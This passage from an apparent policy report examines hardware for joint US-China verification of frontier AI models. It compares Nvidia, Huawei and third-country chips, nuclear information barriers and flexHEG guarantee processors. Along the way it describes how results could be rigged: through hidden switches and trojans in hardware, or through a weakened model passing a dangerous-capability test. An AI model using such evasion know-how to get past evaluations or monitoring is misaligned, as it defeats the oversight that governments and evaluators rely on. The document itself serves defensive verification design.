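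Memory matters more because the model has to fit in it. The full version of the 950DT has 144 gigabytes, so eight would have 1,152 gigabytes, slightly more than eight of the H200s that the United States now licenses for China. Epoch AI expects most of this year's 950DTs to have only 96 gigabytes, which would reduce the total to 768 gigabytes. Eight chips are a negligible share of Huawei's output, and the company began showing its Ascend clusters to foreign buyers this year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026).

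Moving an American model to Ascend is a more awkward problem than speed. Its developers would have to adapt software written for other chips, and a poor conversion could weaken the model. A laboratory might welcome that, because a weaker model is more likely to pass a test for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese side could guard against this by first running the converted model on public questions and comparing its scores with those from the laboratory's ordinary service.

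### Shopping for a third-country machine

Rival states could avoid choosing between Nvidia and Huawei by using a chip from a country outside the rivalry. Several such countries design suitable chips, but they rely on the same few companies to manufacture them.

| Part | Candidate | Where it is made | Other dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Rhea1, from SiPearl of France | TSMC, Taiwan | Arm processor cores |
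| Main processor | Monaka, from Fujitsu of Japan, planned for 2027 | TSMC, Taiwan | Arm architecture; packaging technology from Broadcom, a US company |
| Accelerator | IPU, from Graphcore of Britain | TSMC, Taiwan | SoftBank ownership |
| Accelerator | Rebel-Quad, from Rebellions of South Korea | Samsung, South Korea | Samsung memory |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung or SK hynix | Mainly South Korea | The main rival suppliers are in the US and China |

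A chip from an acceptable country may still be unsuitable. Rhea1 uses an Arm core that predates CCA, so it cannot run Arm's newer confidential virtual machines, though Monaka should be able to. Graphcore has a TEE design for its accelerator, the IPU, that, like Huawei's, does not rely on the main processor being secure. Dhar and colleagues object that Graphcore's design requires extensive hardware changes and does not support interactive AI software. The IPU also has less than a gigabyte of on-chip memory, so a frontier model would need a great many of them. Graphcore's owner, SoftBank, is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, which a Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to overlook.

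The Rebel-Quad comes closest to a chip from a single third country, because South Korean companies design it, manufacture it and supply its memory. If its maker added a TEE like the one Dhar and colleagues propose, the two states wouldn't need a separate trusted processor. But South Korea is a US treaty ally and hosts American troops. Samsung also has large factories in both Texas and China, so either rival could put pressure on the company.

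Chipmakers in third countries also depend on American suppliers. Samsung and TSMC make their most advanced chips with Dutch lithography machines, whose light sources come from California. Nearly all designers of advanced chips use software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. In May 2025 the US government ordered such companies to stop selling design software to China, then lifted the order in July. A software supplier would struggle to hide a trojan in someone else's chip, but its government could stop the project by blocking sales of the software.

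The makers of a new neutral chip would also have to compete for memory. TechInsights reported in November 2026 that SK hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2029. Two governments could surely obtain enough for a few dozen chips, though perhaps only by asking the companies and allies they were trying not to rely on.

Chinese accelerators have had foreign parts too. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of the later 910C that found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory. Huawei is now moving to the Chinese suppliers SMIC and CXMT. This change should make its chips more trustworthy to Beijing, but it makes them harder for Washington to accept.

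Ansari treats the concentration of chipmaking as an opportunity for AI governance because it makes controls built into hardware practical while it lasts. That concentration also makes it harder for a state to find an independent supplier.

### What a neutral flag changes

More countries in the supply chain can mean more ways to cheat. Suppose that five suppliers each have a 2 per cent chance of giving a hostile agency a way into the chip, and that one way in is enough. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

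1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, and a memory maker has far fewer opportunities than a chip designer. But adding suppliers raises the risk, whereas adding independent countersignatures to a report lowers it.

Trusting a neutral vendor also has a bad precedent. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which valued the fact that it was Swiss. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993. China and the Soviet Union never became customers because they suspected the company had ties to the West. China would have good reason to be just as suspicious of a Swiss, Japanese or Korean AI chip.

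Combining components from both rivals would protect more against forgery. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a system in which a processor's TEE and a separate TPM both contribute to attestation. The TPM generates its own key, which a certificate authority of the customer's choice certifies. A treaty machine could pair an American processor with a Chinese security chip that has a Chinese certificate, and a forger would have to defeat both. This would do little to prevent a leak, because the security chip cannot inspect the inside of the processor or encrypt its memory, so a hidden function in the processor could still expose the weights.

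Washington would therefore distrust Huawei hardware almost as much as Beijing distrusts Nvidia's. China would distrust a Japanese or South Korean vendor somewhat less than Nvidia, because an American court order would not directly reach the company's keys, and a US agency would need an ally's help or a covert operation to get them. The United States would probably accept such a vendor too. The remaining risk to China depends on how far Tokyo or Seoul would resist a request from Washington, and both depend on American protection. India or Brazil might seem more independent to Beijing, but neither makes an accelerator that could run a frontier model.

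## What nuclear inspectors learned about electronics built by the other side

Even with a neutral chip, two rivals would rely on a machine that neither could fully check. Nuclear weapons researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. When a state promises to dismantle warheads, its treaty partner wants proof that the objects it presents are real warheads. Radiation measurements could provide that proof, but they could also reveal the weapon's design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and shows inspectors only a pass or fail.

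*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement (bans on acquiring weapons, limits on the US and Russian arsenals, and test bans). For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging for inspection in general but is weak evidence about secure electronics, because inspectors relied heavily on counting, weighing and tape measures. For example, under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the host country put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their details.

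Baker concludes that nuclear arms control "offers no obvious analogues to software or hardware-centered verification". That fairly describes the treaties that have been in force. The closest analogues are information barriers, which no treaty has used.

### Two tests for one device

Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has studied how two states could trust the same instrument. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) describe two checks. The host, which owns the warhead, certifies the device by confirming that it won't release secrets. The inspector authenticates it by gaining enough confidence that its result reflects the object's true state. A shared enclave raises the same two fears, of leaks and of forged results.

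Either test is fairly easy to pass alone. A box that always shows a green light reveals no secrets, and a detector that displays all its data is easy to authenticate. Since 1994, the United States has used radiation signatures to identify plutonium cores in closed containers at its Pantex weapons plant, but it doesn't have to satisfy another country there.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because the other could tamper with it during its own examination. Suppose American technicians certify a device and give it to Russian inspectors to examine privately. When it comes back, the Americans can't be sure the Russians haven't added a transmitter. If the Americans then examine it again in private, the Russians can't be sure the Americans haven't added a way to turn the light green.

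Testing the device together does not rule out tampering. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns of hidden switches, which make equipment behave correctly in tests and give false results in real use. Inspectors could take the device apart to look for a switch, but not after it has measured a real warhead, because it might still hold secret data about the warhead.

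The host has to consider indirect leaks too. Tolk describes a device that stops once it has counted enough radiation, so a short measurement reveals a strong source. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) suggests making the device wait until an agreed time before it shows the result. A shared enclave could do the same, since the time a model takes to finish a test could reveal something about its size.

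Glaser and colleagues know of one US information barrier that the host certified for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost 30 years of research had produced no barrier that satisfied host and inspector at the same time.

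### An American X-ray machine at a Soviet missile plant

The Soviet Union accepted American electronics that X-rayed its missile containers. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles and let American inspectors live outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check what came out. The Americans brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could show whether a missile inside a railcar was of a banned type. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve the machine, its technical documents and its operating procedures before scanning could start.

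In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about joint procedures, X-ray safety and the storage of data on magnetic tape. They presumably objected to the tape because Americans could study a stored image at length. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until the Soviets moved it out on 9 March. Two more railcars left unscanned the same day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the scanner was in regular use by the end of March.

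CargoScan is the best precedent for a state accepting a rival's hardware, but its task was simpler than an information barrier's. The Americans had built the machine and kept it in their own compound, so they had little need to authenticate it. The Soviets had agreed to let them see the image it produced, so it did not have to hide data from its operators. The inspectors also had another way to check. During the dispute, they asked to look inside the first missile's canister, and the Soviets opened it.

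States now routinely accept other foreign equipment. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) installs cameras, seals and radiation detectors in nuclear plants, sometimes close to secret centrifuge designs. The cameras do not transmit live pictures. Under START I, a 1991 treaty, the host provided some of the inspectors' equipment and checked the rest. Inspectors could use calibration standards to detect sabotage. In each case, the host controlled what the instrument could detect or send. Such control would be much harder with an enclave that holds a model's weights.

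### Joint prototypes

VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes how the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied from 1996 to 2002 how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. This led to a plutonium-measuring device called AVNG. Smith writes in *AVNG* that all three took part in the initial design and the United States paid for the device. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it and demonstrated it to an American and Russian audience in June 2009.

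*AVNG System Demonstration* describes the device's two modes. In secure mode it showed only red or green lights. In open mode it measured unclassified material and displayed all the data, so inspectors could see that the detectors worked. Open mode was a sensible addition, but it could not rule out a hidden switch, because a device that can detect its mode could be built to give false results only in secure mode. MacArthur and colleagues point out that the project explored some of the problems of joint development but was not a full example of it.

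Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Britain could not share weapon secrets with Norway, so an early version of the equipment detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in. A later version checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the partners tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012.

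The device's builders wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate. They recommend that both sides agree on the data, the analysis and every part of the hardware and software in a joint design. They call the device a "research tool" and list no plans to use it in real inspections. Like the AI trials in enclaves, it hardly tests whether rivals would accept the result, because two friendly governments built it.

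Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to catch cheating. They argue that verification has to produce high confidence however little the parties trust each other. By that standard, choosing a friendlier vendor for an enclave is only a partial solution, because it improves trust without making the chip easier to check.

### Several copies, chosen at random

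MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to avoid the contest over which side gets to examine the device in private last. Both sides design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. Any left over go into storage under both sides' seals. The two sides then test the chosen copy together and use it.

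The host is the last to examine the chosen copy in private, so it can be confident that the copy will not leak its secrets. The inspector never examines that copy in private, but the host did not know which one the inspector would choose. If the host rigged every copy, it would risk discovery when the inspector opened one, and if it rigged only a few, the inspector might not choose any of them. The host has to guard the copies from certification onwards, and the inspector has to watch the chosen one from the moment of selection.

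As with sampling chips, this works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged copy. MacArthur and colleagues admit that people often mention random selection without understanding its practicalities, and that guarding the copies could become expensive. Their joint test needs several kilograms of plutonium or similar material, which belongs to the host, and they can't see how to put a sample in the device without the host knowing which one it is.

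Tolk also suggests what he calls blind buys, in which the parties would buy parts anonymously so that an adversary could not alter them for this use. They would buy enough processors at the start to last for the whole agreement, ideally from one production lot. As with smuggled chips, anonymity protects against tampering with a particular order but not against a weakness in every chip.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another approach, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also provides its own unit for receiving the result. The host can then be sure that its hardware contains no foreign transmitter. The inspector is less well protected, because the host could rig the hardware to change the result even when it runs the inspector's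 program.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser, researchers at Princeton University, decided to make the electronics simple enough to understand completely. Designers of earlier barriers had also aimed for simplicity but mostly failed to achieve it. One US system used five computers, and a later one ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 megahertz.

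They argue that a processor as weak as the 6502 leaves little room for hidden software, and that nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that had not yet been designed. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its whole circuit, and have even built a working replica from separate transistors. This gives inspectors a reference that did not come from the vendor, which they lack for an Nvidia chip.

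The device counts 262,144 gamma rays from an object, sorts them into 12 energy ranges, and compares the counts with those from a reference warhead, which inspectors might pick at random from a deployed missile. The comparison is

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in range i for the object under inspection and Tᵢ is the count for the reference. A total below a negotiated threshold is a pass. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a mock warhead containing cobalt-60, and another 150 after adding a weak caesium source. The device separated the two groups cleanly. A measurement at the count rate they expect in an inspection would take two to three minutes. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

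Glaser and colleagues later proposed storing the reference on a punched card. The device would display the card's hash at every inspection, so the host could not secretly swap cards. This is much like hashing a model to show which one was tested.

The 6502's age is a reason to trust it only if the chip really is old. A company still manufactures the 6502, and a cheat could hide a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest using X-ray microscopes or finding a way to confirm a part's age. This is realistic because the 6502 has so few transistors and they are so large.

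### Measuring without a computer

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) give up digital electronics in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. They argue that inspectors cannot confirm that there is no undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a modern chip. The review that Cankaya quotes came to a similar conclusion about electronic systems in general.

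Kowitt and colleagues' circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons that pass through an object and arrive within two agreed periods, and discards the rest. A uranium foil whose thickness the inspectors do not know disguises the counts. At a US national laboratory, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium plates from depleted ones. Someone could still substitute a rigged part during manufacture or shipping, and the team has not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the cables.

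Another method never records the secret in readable form. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and a physical version does this with objects instead of calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated one that compares two objects by sending neutrons through them. Its detectors need no electronics because they contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

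Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector i with N − Tᵢ bubbles. Tᵢ is the number that a genuine warhead would add, and N is a total that both sides know. The object under inspection then adds Mᵢ, giving

N − Tᵢ + Mᵢ

If the object matches, every detector shows N, apart from random variation. The inspector can examine all of them without learning anything about the warhead.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a trusted reference warhead. A set prepared for the fake would give the wrong total on the reference, so a cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round and about a 97 per cent chance over five rounds. The method also eases the dispute over who examines the equipment last, because after an honest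 test the detectors hold nothing secret and the inspector can keep them.

Interest extends beyond the West. Kowitt and colleagues cite a recent zero-knowledge protocol that uses deep learning, from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The table compares how far the main devices got.

| Device | Participants | Hardware | Furthest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan | US, Soviet Union | American X-ray machine | Inspections under the INF Treaty, from March 1990 |
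| AVNG | US, Russia, IAEA | Russian-built detectors and electronics | Demonstration in Sarov, 2009 |
| UK-Norway barrier | Britain, Norway | Modern 8-bit processor | Tests on plutonium, 2012 |
| Princeton's Apple IIe barrier | University researchers | 6502 processor | Tests on a mock warhead |
| Analog barrier | MIT and a US national laboratory | About 500 separate parts | Tests on uranium plates |
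| Zero-knowledge comparison | University researchers | Bubble detectors | Laboratory demonstration |

### A warhead check and a model evaluation

Baker is cautiously optimistic that AI verification could face problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed, but this depends on preparations, including private and secure ways to check AI hardware. That condition is demanding, since researchers struggled to meet a similar one for information barriers, which are devices that compare a few numbers.

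A model evaluation needs far more computing. Producing one token takes roughly two calculations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. Suppose a 6502 could do a million calculations a second, which is generous because it has no instruction for multiplying. Each token would then take nearly four and a half hours, and a 1,000-token answer about six months. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 19 million times as many as the 6502. The bubble detectors and the analog circuit can't run a model at all.

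The software is also harder to agree on. A warhead check is one fixed measurement, so two states could spend years on 4,000 bytes of code and then never change it. An enclave needs a lot of software that changes with new models and tests, and both sides would have to approve each change. Both sides also have secrets inside the machine, so neither would let the other take it home after use.

The argument that a chip is too old for anyone to have thought of tampering with it does not carry over well either. The H100 went on sale in 2022, the same year that Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese official could easily believe that someone had considered tampering with it. Taking turns as host and inspector also helps less. MacArthur and colleagues expect a host to behave well because it will soon be the inspector, but if every enclave uses American chips,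 the United States is always the vendor's home government, whichever state is hosting.

Evaluating AI models is easier than inspecting warheads in some ways. Joint testing needs no plutonium. Either side could send in a public model whose score both already know, encrypted so that the machine's operator can't tell it from a secret one. A hidden switch inside the chip might still recognise the public model, but the operator could no longer choose when to cheat. Weights are also harder to leak because a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while Princeton's reference data for a warhead fit into 288 bits, which a device could leak by flickering a light a few times. Size gives no protection if someone has recorded the encrypted weights on their way in, because the device would then only need to leak the decryption key, which may be just 256 bits long. That is another reason to bring the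 weights in on a disk.

After 30 years there is still no working barrier, partly because governments have not needed one. US and Russian treaties limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count, and never required anyone to measure a warhead. No government has had to choose between accepting an imperfect barrier and losing a treaty it wanted. An AI agreement could also start with things that are easy to count, such as chips and data centres, but counting chips does not show whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

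## Proposals for hardware designed jointly or held on neutral ground

If an agreement does require testing particular models, the parties could follow the advice from the British-Norwegian warhead project and design every part of the shared device together. No AI chip on sale was designed that way, and a finished chip is very hard to check. If engineers from both states chose the design, watched the factory make the device and guarded it from then on, they would depend much less on inspecting it at the end.

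*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes using a device to examine a secret model and report only whether it complied with the rules. An outside inspector could do the same, but according to the paper, the major powers are unlikely to agree on one they would trust. Anyone could read the design of the device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG.

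### The parts of a flexHEG device

The central component is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose chip that sits between an AI accelerator and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that go in and out, encrypt them, and sign statements about them. In a shared enclave, it would admit the Chinese laboratory's weights and the US institute's questions, check that the approved test program was running, and release only the pass or fail result.

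How the guarantee processor connects to the accelerator determines how much the two sides still have to take on trust. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the same study, favour an "interlock", which puts the processor directly on the accelerator's data path. One way to build it is to replace the network card, which a third party might be able to do without the accelerator maker's help. A guarantee processor plugged into a spare slot would be easier to add, but a skilled attacker might feed it false readings of the accelerator's memory.

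With an interlock, a hidden function in an Nvidia chip could not directly send the weights out. It could still change the model's answers, and the guarantee processor would then sign the wrong score. The two sides would have to catch that by other means, such as repeating part of the test on a different make of accelerator.

A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs reports, and can also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. This design would stop the interposer attacks on memory wires if the enclosure also covered the server's main processor and its memory.

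Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification, because nobody could then secretly tamper with a large number of devices. A shared enclave needs an enclosure that prevents tampering, because it contains only a few chips and a broken seal would reveal the theft of a laboratory's model weights only after it had happened.

Since the 1990s, banks have used small security modules that wipe their keys when someone drills into them. An AI server is much harder to enclose because eight H200s can give off more than 5 kilowatts of heat, so pipes or air ducts have to pass through the barrier without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure also doesn't protect against software flaws. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from one of IBM's bank modules through a flaw in its programming interface, without opening the case.

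The last part is the procedure for changing the rules. The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if enough named parties have signed it, and these could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. It could also require an update about every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. For a shared enclave, the obvious choice is to require both states' signatures, so either state could stop the machine by refusing to sign a required update.

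### What open designs already provide

Two existing projects cover part of what a guarantee processor needs. One is OpenTitan, a complete security chip with a published logic design, which Google launched in 2019 with the British non-profit lowRISC. It stores keys, checks the first code a computer runs at boot and can attest to what software the computer has started. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes a commercial version, which Google uses in Chromebook laptops.

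Caliptra is an open design for a block that designers build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022, and AMD planned to include it in products from 2026. It measures firmware and gives the chip its identity, functions that Intel, AMD and Nvidia have handled with closed circuits.

Two of Caliptra's features would suit rival states. It can require both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware, and each state could hold one of the two keys. The owner can also add random data after delivery, which the chip uses to derive a second identity that the vendor can't reproduce from its factory records. If each state supplied part of that data, neither would have to rely on the chip's own random number generator, which a trojan could make predictable.

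Publishing a chip's logic design does not fully reveal the finished chip. The manufacturer turns the design into a layout using the foundry's own library of cells, and adds memory blocks, fuses and analog circuits whose designs the foundry or its suppliers usually keep secret. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor in OpenTitan's processor core, Ibex, by swapping two cells. The published design of a Caliptra block inside an AI accelerator would also reveal nothing about the billions of transistors around it.

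Both projects use processor cores based on RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor understands. RISC-V is open, so anyone may build a processor that follows it without paying for a licence. Knowing the instruction set does not reveal how a particular company arranges the circuits. Nvidia says its GPUs contain dozens of small RISC-V cores, but outsiders cannot inspect those cores any better than the rest of the chip.

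RISC-V also looks politically neutral, though American restrictions could still affect it. Its governing body moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after members abroad worried about American trade restrictions. In 2023, members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V that could help China, and in 2024 the department said it was reviewing the risks. The Chinese government has encouraged companies to use RISC-V, while Chinese specialists have worried that the US government could find a way to cut them off. A treaty machine could use RISC-V without resolving these concerns, because two governments that want the machine can agree on one frozen version of the design.

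### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues propose a larger arrangement in which each state would install simple, narrow-purpose verification hardware in its own data centres to provide evidence of what the AI chips there had done. The states would also create a mutually verified data centre, where they could run computations on each other's secrets. Harack and colleagues discuss locating it on neutral territory.

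A treaty could provide for two such centres, with one on neutral ground, and run every important test in both. Suppose that each centre has an independent 5 per cent chance of being under a cheat's control. The chance that the cheat can forge both scores is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 per cent. But the weights would now be in two places, so the chance of a leak from at least one of them rises to

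1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or nearly 10 per cent. The second centre therefore makes more sense for a state that mainly fears false results than for a laboratory that mainly fears theft. As with countersigned reports, much of the gain disappears if both centres use the same chips.

The centres could also lock each result under both parties' keys, so that neither could read it alone. In a simple version, each state gives the enclave a long random number, K_A or K_B, and the enclave outputs

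C = R ⊕ K_A ⊕ K_B

where R is the signed result and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, in such a way that applying the same string twice cancels it. Once both states reveal their numbers, anyone can recover R. Each state must publish a hash of its number beforehand, or it could later reveal a different one and spoil the result.

Whichever state reveals its number last can read the result first and might then refuse to release it. The treaty could count a refusal against whoever refused. A laboratory that hid a fail would be treated as having failed, and an institute that hid a pass would have to accept the pass. The lock controls only the official output, so it would not prevent a leak through a hidden function in the hardware.

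Putting the machine on neutral ground mainly weakens the host's advantage. If it is in Switzerland, neither rival's police can enter at will, and a Swiss body could probably buy American chips for it without a licence. The Swiss government would still control the roads and power supply, and the Crypto AG affair gives China a reason to want its own guards in the room.

### Obstacles and replies

Petrie and Aarne expect trade secrets to be a problem for hardware built into an AI accelerator, because the accelerator's manufacturer would have to help a great deal. They suggest putting the guarantee processor in a separate block whose design outsiders can read, while the rest stays closed. An interlock needs even less help from the manufacturer, because it works without trusting anything inside the accelerator. The foundry's secrets are harder to protect, because inspectors need its cell layouts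 to check even a small chip.

The foundry may matter less if the guarantee processor can be slow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows several accelerators to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, so the eight GPUs could exchange data at full speed inside the enclosure while the processor controlled only the data entering and leaving it. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours to load. A chip made with a 40-nanometre process could handle that rate, and foundries in China, Taiwan, Europe and the United States can all make one.

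At 40 nanometres, microscope inspection found every change that researchers had planted. Photographing one layer of a 10-square-millimetre chip would take about three weeks at the rate Puschner and colleagues achieved. Dorschel and colleagues' advice to avoid cells that look alike would also help, because both states would take part in designing the chip. This seems the most promising part of the proposal because it reduces the hardware that both states must fully trust from an AI server to one small chip and the box around it, although the box is still unproven.

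The published timetables are longer because they mostly concern changing the world's supply of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. A shared enclave needs only a few machines, so the wait for older chips to become useless hardly matters.

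| Approach | Help needed | Published estimate | What both sides still can't inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor built into new accelerators | Accelerator's manufacturer | 1 to 4 years to add; 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | The rest of the accelerator |
| Guarantee processor retrofitted to existing accelerators | Possibly only a third party | Faster than a new chip | The accelerator |
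| New firmware for existing accelerators | Whoever can sign the firmware | Faster than new hardware | The accelerator, including the circuits that run the firmware |
| Verification hardware plus a mutually verified data centre | Both states | "Within a few years" of serious effort | Depends on the chips they choose |

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade. That year is a few weeks away, and no AI accelerator on sale has all the parts flexHEG needs. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even if AI training spreads over many small sites and algorithms improve quickly.

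Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in normal conditions, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent if leaders strongly support it. These limits apply to equipping whole data centres and do not predict the cost of developing the hardware. Two governments building one enclave could easily afford far more than 20 per cent extra, but they would have to pay for the design work without spreading its cost over thousands of machines.

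American export law restricts an open design less than a closed one, because it generally does not cover technology that is already public. Chinese and American engineers could probably work on a published guarantee processor more freely than on Nvidia's firmware. They would still need permission to bring advanced accelerators into China. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitting could help a country that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, since engineers could add the device to accelerators the country already has.

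The states also have to plan for one of them withdrawing. In the 1990s an international consortium, KEDO, began building two nuclear reactors in North Korea under a deal to freeze the country's weapons programme. When the deal collapsed and the workers left in 2006, North Korea refused to let KEDO remove its vehicles and equipment. A host that seized a shared enclave might gain far more than that, unless the enclave erased its keys first.

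FlexHEG's update rule could give either state a way to end the arrangement. If one stopped signing updates, the machine would shut down when the current firmware expired. Three months is too long to leave a frontier model's weights with a government that has just quit the treaty, so the states would want a much shorter interval for this machine and would want to erase the weights after every test. They would also need to decide in advance who may destroy the hardware after a withdrawal and whether earlier test results still count.

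### What the two governments have said

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed shared verification hardware. ARIA's commission shows that a British public body thought flexHEG worth studying, not that a government has offered to use it.

The two governments have started to talk about AI risks more generally. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

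Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) both report these agreements and say the next session was expected by the end of November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By early December, there seems to have been no public report that the session had taken place.

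Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The account does not mention verification. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as Xinhua's Japanese service reported in September. A facility run by the two states would not require either government to give up its position.

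AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. An enclave could do little to check that promise because it tests what a model can do, not who gives the orders. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

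*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western scholars including Wang Dong of Peking University, argues that verification could widen the scope for US-Chinese cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. In Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, called for research on ways for states to verify each other's safety claims. Both suggest that respected people in China take verification seriously, but these people are outside government and cannot commit Beijing to accepting particular hardware.

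Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, is closer to the government but does not speak for it. Citing people on the Chinese side of the talks, it said the November session would take up specific problems. It suggested agreeing on what counts as a serious risk and on which incidents to report and how fast, and giving more countries a voice. In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri wanted the governments' next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal is closer to the running case, since a shared enclave is useful only once the two sides have agreed on a test.

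Several American specialists advise against starting with anything so ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining or discussing export controls. At an event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing, including how to build sandboxes that can contain a model.

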